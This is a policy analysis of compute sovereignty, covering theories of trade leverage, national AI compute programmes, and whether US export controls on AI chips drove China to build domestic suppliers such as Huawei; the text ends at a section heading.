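According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country's dependence on a trading partner comes down to how well it could replace that partner, as a buyer and as a seller, if the trade stopped. The side that can more easily do without the trade has the leverage. For example, if a country that spends $2 billion a year on Nvidia's chips could no longer buy them, its AI projects could halt, while Nvidia would lose about half a per cent of its data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

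Hirschman made this argument in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Akimitsu recounts that Hirschman also argued that a large state can steer its trade towards smaller partners and later exploit their dependence. To measure a country's vulnerability, the book proposed an index of how much its trade relied on a few partners. This later became the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities now apply to companies.

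In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Their examples are the internet and the messaging system banks use to arrange payments abroad. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

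The state also needs domestic institutions that let it order a cutoff. According to Farrell and Newman's 2019 analysis, the United States and its allies could both monitor and block bank messages. American agencies could also monitor much of the world's internet traffic, but they had no legal mechanism for cutting other countries off from the internet.

*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) points out that American law can give the authorities access to data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. Export law also lets the American government restrict other countries' access to compute. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three tiers, with preferential access for 18 close allies and caps on imported computing power for most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule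 in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but it kept the underlying authority and used it against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman criticise, expected this kind of advantage to fade because they thought that the world had several possible hubs and that the gaps in its networks would fill over time. This has partly happened in cloud services, where Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent now offer an alternative to the American companies in many countries, but there is much less choice in chips.

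### Balancing, siding and hedging

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have no higher authority to protect them, so they tend to balance against whichever state is strongest, by building up their own strength or forming alliances. Stephen Walt replied in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that strength is only one part of a threat. A state also looks more dangerous if it is nearby, it is well equipped to attack, or others distrust its intentions. Walt found that bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger state, was less common than balancing, and he expected it mainly from weak states without allies to help them.

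Waltz and Walt were both writing about military power. Applied to compute, Waltz's theory implies that even America's allies should want their own supply, while Walt's implies that they would not seek one until they began to doubt America's intentions.

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did this after decades of alliance with Washington, which fits Waltz better than Walt, although European governments also wanted the work for their own industries. The comparison with compute is imperfect because a navigation system can serve any number of users for years once its satellites are in orbit,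 while a computing programme has to ration its chips and replace them regularly.

Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) argues that states often join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it, even if nobody is threatening them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a good example. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Few countries that have tried to keep their distance from the United States have plans on that scale.

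Some states hedge by keeping good enough relations with two rivals to rely on either. The political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik used the idea in 2008 to explain how Malaysia and Singapore dealt with a rising China. Malaysia now hosts data centres of both Amazon and Alibaba, so its companies could switch from one to the other if a government cut them off. Hedging fails if either rival insists on exclusivity, as the United States partly did with the UAE.

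Lehdonvirta and colleagues tested whether trade, pressure from the two great powers, or host governments' own choices best explains where American and Chinese cloud companies have their data centres. They counted the sites of six companies worldwide in October 2023. Countries that imported more from the United States or China also hosted more of that country's data centres. Countries with a history of conflict with one of the two were much less likely to host its companies, even after allowing for the damage that conflict does to trade.

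They conclude that host governments' choices matter more than pressure from the leading powers, and that having two sets of hubs gives smaller states a freedom they lacked when there was only one. The evidence is less decisive, because a cloud company may avoid a hostile country when its own government forbids it to go there, and the data would look the same as if the host had kept it out. The census also predates most national AI programmes and counts ordinary cloud services as well as AI chips.

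A state that feared a rival's AI enough might be tempted to threaten or attack the rival's projects instead of trying to match its AI, an argument that Patell and Guest (2026) discuss in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

### Why defences against coercion can cost everyone

Building at home can be sensible for each country but wasteful for all countries together. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows this with a model of international payments. A dominant country, the hegemon, provides a global payment service, and each of the other countries can also use its own. The global service becomes more useful as more countries join, while a home service benefits only from domestic users.

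The other governments move first, by subsidising the home service or restricting the foreign one. The hegemon then makes demands, such as payments, trade restrictions or political concessions, and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses. A country will accept any demand that costs it less than losing access. If access is worth *V_in* to a country and it would be left with *V_out* without it, the largest demand the hegemon can make is

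D = V_in − V_out

Suppose access is worth 100 to each country, and a country without it would have 40. The hegemon can demand up to 60, so the country may keep only 40. If the country's government spends 10 subsidizing a home service that raises the fallback from 40 to 70, the hegemon can demand only 30, and the country keeps 60 after paying for the subsidy.

Every government has the same incentive, and as governments move to home services, the global service becomes less useful to those that remain. In the basic version of the model, they all leave. With these invented figures, each ends up with 60, but could have had 100 if the hegemon had made no demands and nobody had built defences.

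The hegemon loses too, because it has nobody left to threaten. It can do better by limiting its demands in advance. If other countries believed that it would never ask for more than 20, they would stay in the global service and keep 80. Clayton and colleagues think that hegemons support international organisations partly for this reason, since rules that bind the hegemon persuade others to keep depending on it.

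Such a promise would rule out acts like the June 2026 directive. The Commerce Department issued the directive without published criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. France's president publicly objected that Europe could not rely on AI that another country could turn off at any moment. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, which showed allies that their access could depend on being on a list.

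The model also has a more encouraging result. The hegemon's power rises very steeply as its share of an input approaches 100 per cent, so a small amount of diversification can remove a lot of it. The calculation needs only the hegemon's share of spending on the input, *s*, and a number, *ε*, for how easily buyers can substitute one source for another. In the standard formula of this type, losing the hegemon's supply multiplies the cost of the input by

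(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

The table uses an illustrative *ε* of 3, which means that buyers can switch fairly easily.

| Hegemon's share of the input | Cost of the input after losing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times as much |
| 75% | 2 times |
| 85% | 2.6 times |
| 95% | 4.5 times |

Reducing the dominant country's share of supply from 95 to 85 per cent more than halves the extra cost of a cut-off. For AI chips, most countries are near the top of this range, where a small reduction makes a large difference. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic based on research at Oxford, puts American companies' share of AI chips above 95 per cent. Buying from AMD or Google instead of Nvidia would not protect a country from an American cut-off, because all three companies are American. Only a supplier beyond the reach of American law would help, and there is hardly one for advanced chips outside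 China.

Compute also differs from payments in how much is lost when a country builds its own system. Nvidia's CUDA software becomes more useful as more programmers learn it, much as a global payment service does as more people join. But a national data centre full of Nvidia's chips still runs CUDA, so it loses very little of that benefit. It also does little to help a country if Washington stops the sale of new chips. Governments have mostly chosen the defence that harms the rest of the world least, and it protects them mainly against their cloud providers.

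### Counting a country's compute

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled one of the largest public datasets of AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and it probably overstates the share of countries with large public machines, because governments usually announce their supercomputers and companies often don't. But the American share is close to the 72 per cent that Epoch AI estimated from customs records.

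Both estimates are based on where the machines are. Richardson and colleagues note that Pilz and colleagues do not examine in depth which governments have legal power over the companies that run the machines. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权*, a paper on compute sovereignty that circulates as a Chinese repost, therefore ask separately how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chips' designers come from.

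They applied the test to nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro reports that they found 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. These counts don't measure the size of the regions. The EU has one more region than the United States, even though the United States has more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

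Whether Britain has its own compute depends on which level is considered. It passes the first level because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have cloud regions there. It also has a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

Britain does not meet the second level by the census's count, since none of the nine companies is British. But the census leaves out public machines such as Isambard-AI and smaller local providers such as the British neocloud Nscale, and these give Britain some domestically owned compute. The public sector has little of it. Isambard-AI's chips are of the H100's generation, so the machine has roughly 5,400 H100e, or 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

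Britain fails the third level. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, and SoftBank now owns Graphcore, the British company that tried to compete with Nvidia. According to Voronoi, only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers.

Not every government needs to pass every level. One that worries about foreign courts reading its health records should care most about who runs the data centre, while one that fears an export ban should care about who designs the chips. Some governments care more about regulating what crosses their borders, which *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls interdependence sovereignty. In AI this mainly means controlling data flows, which a country can regulate strictly without owning any chips.

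Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose two percentages: the share of a nation's AI computing power that comes from sources it controls, and the share of frontier models in each generation that are its own. If a country's companies use 100 units of computing power and 5 come from domestic sources, it scores 5 per cent on the first. That percentage can mislead on its own, because a poor country with one small computer and no access to foreign clouds would score 100 per cent. To avoid this, they also measure total computing power.

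### What governments have promised and delivered

Governments announce targets more readily than they report deliveries. The table lists the funding, promised capacity and latest dated evidence of progress for the main programmes outside the United States and China.

| Programme | Money | Promised | Evidence of progress | Owner | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | about €10 billion, 2021–27 | 19 sites | JUPITER in Germany, about 24,000 chips, opened September 2025 | public bodies | Nvidia, some AMD |
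| EU gigafactories | €20 billion fund | 4 or 5 sites, about 100,000 chips each | still planned in mid-2026 | European-led groups | foreign |
| Britain | £225 million for Isambard-AI | 20 times more public research compute by 2030 | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips, opened July 2025 | University of Bristol | Nvidia |
| India | about $1.2 billion | at least 10,000 chips | about 38,000 chips for rent by late 2025 | private cloud companies | mostly Nvidia |
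| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI to 2030 | no single chip target | ABCI 3.0, 6,128 chips, opened January 2025 | national research institute | Nvidia |
| South Korea | about $1 billion for the first 13,000 chips | over 260,000 chips, about 50,000 for the state | first 13,000 ordered in 2025 | state and large companies | Nvidia |
| Canada | C$2 billion | no chip total | C$240 million for the AI company Cohere, December 2024 | mixed | mostly Nvidia |
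| UAE | about $148 billion since 2024, at home and abroad | 5-gigawatt campus | American approval for up to 35,000 chips, November 2025 | the Emirati company G42, with American partners | Nvidia |
| Saudi Arabia | over $100 billion planned | 2.2 gigawatts | American approval for up to 35,000 chips, November 2025 | HUMAIN, a state-backed company | Nvidia, AMD |

The sums in the second column measure different things. Japan's includes support for chip factories, and the UAE's, which Woodward and Rogoyski call a reported figure, includes investments in other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the UAE and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment, so most of the other programmes are small.

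Europe's gigafactories would be large for public projects, yet they might not keep up with a single American company. Five sites would have about 500,000 chips in total. Woodward and Rogoyski put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 550,000, with a stated path to a million. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so the hardware for five sites would cost $15 billion to $25 billion. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

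India and Canada have spent less by leaving much of the ownership to companies. India subsidises the chips that researchers and start-ups rent from approved private providers. Canada gave Cohere, its best-known AI developer, up to C$240 million towards computing capacity, and Cohere chose an Ontario data centre that CoreWeave was to run. Canadian public money is therefore helping an American neocloud to expand. The machines would be in Canada, but they would fail Hawkins and colleagues' second test.

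South Korea's total is mostly corporate, though it looks like a national programme. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver would together take about 210,000 of the 260,000 chips. If all the chips are Blackwells, the state's 50,000 would come to 125,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans but the least freedom to choose their suppliers. The press reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Six months later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell-class chips each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, or roughly 175,000 H100e in total. Approval does not guarantee delivery, and the total is a small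 fraction of what either country wants. Data centres in the Gulf also face physical risks. Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has targeted data centres with drones.

The dates give limited support to the idea that fear of Washington started these programmes. Britain announced Isambard-AI in 2023, India approved its programme in March 2024, and Canada published its strategy in December 2024, all before the American tier rule. Europe announced its gigafactories in February 2025, a month after the rule and a few weeks after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, so either fear or rivalry could explain its timing. The June 2026 directive came too late to have caused any of these programmes, though it may affect how much governments now spend.

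A frontier-scale programme is out of reach for most states. As a fallback, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running open-weight models for government and essential services on machines the country controls. This would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

### Coalitions

Countries that cannot afford much compute alone can share the cost. The European Union's AI Factories do this through EuroHPC, a joint body that pools European and national money to buy supercomputers. Researchers in one member state can apply for time on a machine in another.

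Alliances tend to suffer from free-riding. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained that NATO's largest members paid a disproportionate share of its costs because smaller members enjoyed much of the protection regardless of what they contributed. Suppose a shared emergency data centre would cost $4 billion and be worth $600 million to each of ten countries. It would be worth $6 billion to them together, but none would build it alone, and each would do best if the others paid.

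A coalition can limit free-riding by giving computing time only to members that contribute, but it cannot restrict gains in bargaining power in the same way. If the shared data centre made Washington more reluctant to cut anyone off, a country that had paid nothing would benefit as well.

The United States has formed its own coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its first declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first meeting without signing, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, took part as a guest.

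Pax Silica is a political declaration that does not pool chips or guarantee members a supply. By Clayton and colleagues' reasoning, it would reassure members more if it limited what the United States could do to them. Members may still expect practical benefits, such as easier licences or American investment, so joining is closer to bandwagoning for profit than to balancing. The declaration also attracts countries that are building compute at home.

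Proposals for cooperation without the United States and China are less advanced. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* suggests that other countries pool a modest amount of compute, enough to make their dependence reversible and their rules credible. The reasoning is that a government can hardly enforce a rule against a foreign AI company if it has no fallback when the company leaves. Like a hyperscaler that wants a discount from Nvidia, the government needs a believable threat to do without its supplier.

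Brookings (2026) recommends what it calls managed interdependence. Governments would map their dependencies layer by layer, find more suppliers where they can, and use standards and public purchasing to make switching between them easier. This costs less than pooled data centres, but it cannot help much at layers with only one supplier.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, argues that Europe should stay in the American system because no other source of frontier compute exists. It opposes excluding cloud providers by nationality and favours faster permits for data centres, more electricity and deeper capital markets. Most of these measures would help European companies whatever their view of Washington. But they would also help Amazon, Microsoft and Google expand in Europe, which would leave a government with more data centres to replace if it lost trust in American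 law.

### Does sovereign compute change the supplier?

Sovereign programmes often strengthen Nvidia, the company whose dominance they are supposed to reduce. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it expected to earn more than $20 billion from sovereign AI that financial year, over twice as much as the year before.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, 13 million of them Nvidia's. To see the effect on concentration, suppose governments had bought another million from Nvidia and owned the machines themselves.

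| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of chip design | 65% | 66.7% |
| Nvidia's contribution to the design index | 4,225 | about 4,440 |
| Google's share of ownership | 25% | 23.8% |
| Google's contribution to the ownership index | 625 | about 570 |

Ownership would become slightly less concentrated, while chip design would become slightly more concentrated. If Nvidia had already sold every chip it could make, the million chips would have come out of other customers' orders. Nvidia's share would then stay at 65 per cent, and only the owners would change. The common claim that sovereign compute changes the owner and leaves the supplier in place is therefore most accurate during a shortage, because at other times the supplier's share grows.

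Owning its chips still protects a country from some threats. If Washington orders it, an American cloud company can close a foreign customer's account in days. A chip in a government's own building keeps working, even if the government can never buy another. This protection weakens as demand grows and the chips age. If a country planned to double its compute every year and lost access to new chips today, in two years it would have only a quarter of what it had planned.

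The protection also depends on who operates the machines. In the Center for a New American Security's index, about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Richardson and colleagues found that, among foreign data-centre projects that reportedly had AI uses, American companies operated 56 per cent by value and domestic companies 19 per cent.

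Nvidia's dominance has exceptions. Finland's LUMI supercomputer, which EuroHPC part-funded, runs on AMD's chips, and France has chosen AMD for a new machine called Alice Recoque. These purchases give Nvidia some competition, although the American government can block AMD's exports as easily as Nvidia's.

Only a domestic chip industry would change which country supplies a state's chips, and a few governments are trying to build one. South Korea has encouraged its start-ups Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which design chips for running AI models. Japan is paying much of the cost of Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. Rapidus relies on manufacturing technology from the American company IBM and lithography machines from ASML. If it succeeds, Japan would have an alternative to TSMC but would still depend on both companies.

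## Did export controls push China to build a rival chip supply?

China is the main target of American export controls on AI chips and the only country besides the United States whose own companies supply such chips in large numbers. It is therefore the best test of whether cutting off a buyer creates a rival supplier. Chinese companies now buy far fewer chips from Nvidia and far more from China's Huawei. But China was funding a domestic chip industry years before the controls, and its share of the world's compute has been falling.

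### Controls and reversals

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names firms that American companies may not supply without a licence. In October 2022 the department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. Nvidia designed weaker chips that the rules still allowed, and the department later restricted those too.

| Date | American action | What followed |
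|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, with about 15 per cent of the H200's calculating speed |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | China bans gallium exports to the United States a day later |
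| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia's H20 sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for a share of the revenue | Beijing opposes purchases, and Nvidia reportedly halts production |
| December 2025 | Approves the faster H200 | Nvidia sells some in 2026, then stops |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Rule takes effect on 19 November |

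The American and Chinese governments both changed position quickly on Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of these chips in the spring of 2025, just before it needed a licence. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang persuaded President Trump to lift the ban in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but that the Chinese government then banned the chip, citing security risks. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. Colette Kress, its finance chief, blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

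Much the same happened with the H200. Chinese companies had to ask Beijing for approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H100's generation in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, and then stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

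The November 2026 rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and formally withdraws the three-tier rule of January 2025.

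### What Chinese companies can make

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend AI chips it makes, and outside estimates for 2025 differ fourfold. Epoch AI gathered the main ones. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's two main models, about 0.35 of an H100 for the older 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
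| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 0.56 million |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 0.39 million |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 0.07–0.15 million |
| Epoch AI's own best estimate | about 800,000 | 0.53 million |

Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China. Until the rules tightened, Huawei obtained processor dies from TSMC and memory from foreign suppliers. Some of the growth in "Chinese" chips in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from chips that were designed in China but used foreign-made parts.

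Even the 910C has less than a third of a Blackwell's peak speed. Huawei tries to make up for this by linking very many chips into one system, which takes more networking equipment and electricity for the same work. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, it is unclear how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice.

Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, is much smaller but has grown faster. Judging by its annual report, it sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, up from about 25,000 a year earlier. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026. The Siyuan 590 cost about $8,500 in 2025 and has roughly a quarter of an H100's peak speed, so its buyers paid about $33,000 per H100e, compared with about $15,000 for Blackwell buyers. A Chinese company free to buy either would need a good reason to pay more than twice as much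 per H100e.

Manufacturing is the main obstacle to producing more and better chips. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes the Siyuan 590 with a process similar to one TSMC introduced in 2018. It has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and produces more defects. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese article, reports that Huawei hopes to use a new chip design method to match the transistor density of a far more advanced process by 2031. Huawei has not shown that it can do this.

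Memory could run short sooner. If a 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the estimated seven million stacks Samsung shipped to China just before the December 2024 controls would be enough for about 875,000 chips, a little more than Huawei's output in 2025. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, is developing high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei announced in 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use memory it designed itself. Until Chinese high-bandwidth memory is available in large quantities, making more processors would not by itself give China many more AI chips.

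### Who sells to Chinese buyers?

Chinese customers received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia supplied 678,000 (34 per cent) and Huawei 572,000 (28 per cent). Four other Chinese designers (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon) together supplied 19 per cent. Chinese companies therefore had at least 47 per cent of the market, and probably more, because IDC tracked 11 Chinese chip makers and the article gives shares for only five.

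IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips to China in the first half of 2025, or 64 per cent of a market of 1.9 million. A year later, its shipments had fallen by more than 500,000 chips while the market had grown slightly, so other suppliers had fully replaced the lost chips in number.

However, counting chips is a poor way to compare computing power. A 910C is rated about five times as fast as an H20 but slower than an H200, and IDC does not say which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Its Nvidia total is surprisingly high, since Nvidia had not begun shipping H200s to China by the end of January 2026. Epoch AI found that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in 2025 as China's leading current source of rated computing power.

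Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, made a similar claim in 2026, saying the company estimates that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. Kiến Thức notes that nobody has verified this independently. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese designers to take nearly the whole market. Their share is well below that in IDC's figures, though Nvidia's withdrawal in November could raise it.

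### How much compute does China have?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5 per cent of the world's compute, counting only chips bought legally or made in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100e, about 14 per cent of the world's compute.

| Source of compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI (H100e) | ChinaTalk (H100e) |
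|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | about 0.4 million, Nvidia only | 0.46 million |
| Chinese chips | about 0.7 million, mostly Huawei | 0.90 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 0.45 million (0.19–1.3 million) |
| Capacity rented abroad | not estimated | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) |
| Total | about 1.8 million | 2.8 million |

The two estimates are fairly close for chips inside China. Most of the difference comes from rented capacity, which is the least certain part. ChinaTalk derived it partly from reports about Chinese companies' data centres in South-East Asia, then added an allowance for undiscovered sites. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end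 of 2027. By ChinaTalk's figures, it was already more than a third at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how much computing power was smuggled into China. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100e that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted from legitimate supply chains. It assumes that about three-quarters of such diversion goes undetected, and allows for false reports and for shipments that never reached China. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by what each is likely to sell. The two methods give 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both rely on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

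Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the AI training compute that China acquired in 2024. Because this range is so wide, it is hard to say how much the controls have reduced Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's best chips.

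### Why Chinese chips can gain at home while China falls behind

The table shows how Huawei's share of Chinese purchases and China's share of world compute changed in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. These shares also depend on what Chinese companies buy from other suppliers and how fast the rest of the world buys, respectively. The table leaves out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese designers, and assumes that Nvidia sold a million H20s in 2024 and half a million in 2025.

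| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in China (H100e) | 0.18 million | 0.71 million |
| Nvidia chips bought legally (H100e) | 0.33 million | 0.40 million |
| Huawei's share of the two | 35% | 64% |
| World total (H100e) | about 6.7 million | 20 million |
| China's share of the world total | 7.6% | 5.6% |

China's compute more than doubled, almost entirely because of Huawei, but the world's tripled, so China's share fell. Including smuggled chips, the fall was smaller, from about 10 per cent to 9. The decline may well have continued in 2026. Judging by IDC's figures, Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, but so did Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue, and Nvidia's newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

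By a rough calculation, Huawei's 0.7 million H100e would fill between a third and four-fifths of the gap that export controls left in China's supply of Nvidia chips, and less if Huawei would have made some of them anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 per cent of Nvidia's A100s before the 2022 controls. At that share, they would have bought 1.3 million to 2.6 million of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. They legally bought 0.4 million, which leaves a gap of 0.9 million to 2.2 million. On Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, Huawei's chips and smuggled chips together would fill about three-fifths of the larger gap and more than the whole of the smaller one.

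### Did the controls help Huawei or hold it back?

Huang says that American policy forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Both could be right about the facts, because Huang is talking about Huawei's share of the Chinese market and McGuire is talking about how far Chinese chip making lags behind Nvidia.

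The controls cannot have started China's programme. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. A year later its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the US put it on the Entity List. But the US had already given China a reason to worry earlier that year, when it briefly cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, from American suppliers. ZTE had to stop most of its business.

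The programme grew after the controls began. A second round of the fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, and a third raised 344 billion in 2024. This growth is consistent with a state balancing against a threat, but also with a government that was pleased with its industrial policy and had more to spend.

There is better evidence that the controls changed what buyers did. Before April 2025, Chinese technology companies could buy either the H20 or Huawei's 910B, which had more than twice the H20's rated processing performance. They still bought about a million H20s in 2024, while Huawei shipped about 450,000 Ascend chips. The H20 had fast memory, which made it good at running models, and it worked with CUDA. After a decade of state support, these companies still did not prefer Chinese chips, though Huawei might not have been able to supply many more.

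Cambricon's sales changed sharply once the H20 was unavailable. In 2024 one customer, reportedly ByteDance, provided 79 per cent of Cambricon's revenue. In 2025 Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold, it gained four large new buyers, and the average price of its chip rose by 26 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the H20 ban probably accelerated demand. But the US ban lasted only about three months, and after that the H20 was kept out mainly by Beijing. The Chinese government is therefore partly responsible for the captive market that Huang describes.

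Controls on chips give Huawei buyers, but controls on tools and memory limit how many chips it can sell them. Xu said that Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it cannot meet demand at home. A company that already sells everything it makes cannot produce much more right away just because it has more customers. It can raise prices and invest the profit, but it still needs equipment that the controls restrict.

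The United States could in theory have restricted only chipmaking tools and kept selling the chips, which would have left Huawei with weaker demand as well as limited supply. But Chinese AI developers would then have had much more compute, which the chip controls were meant to prevent. Judging the policy therefore depends on whether it matters more to slow China's AI developers now or its chip designers over the next decade.

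### Evidence with a comparison group

Judging how the controls affected Huawei's growth since 2022 requires a comparison. Nvidia is a rough one, because it faced the same boom in demand without the same restrictions on manufacturing. Between 2024 and 2025, Huawei's output, measured in H100 equivalents, rose about 2.9-fold, while Nvidia's rose almost threefold. Huawei only kept pace despite having a protected market, which fits the idea that limited supply was holding it back. Cambricon grew faster than Nvidia, but from a very small base.

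Made in China 2025 covered electric cars as well as chips. The United States placed no comparable controls on foreign technology for electric cars, and Chinese manufacturers became world leaders. State support can evidently build a strong industry without export controls. Advanced chips are harder to make than cars, however, and depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Economists have studied the effects on American suppliers more carefully. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar unaffected companies. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock-market value, and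 their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The researchers found no sign that these suppliers replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

The finding about untargeted customers matters most here because if American companies drop Chinese buyers they could legally serve, more Chinese companies have to look for other suppliers than the rules alone would require. The study did not track whether those buyers turned to Chinese firms, and it covered many industries, so it does not settle what happened in AI chips. Still, it suggests controls can push business towards Chinese suppliers even where Washington did not intend it.

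### Doing more with fewer chips

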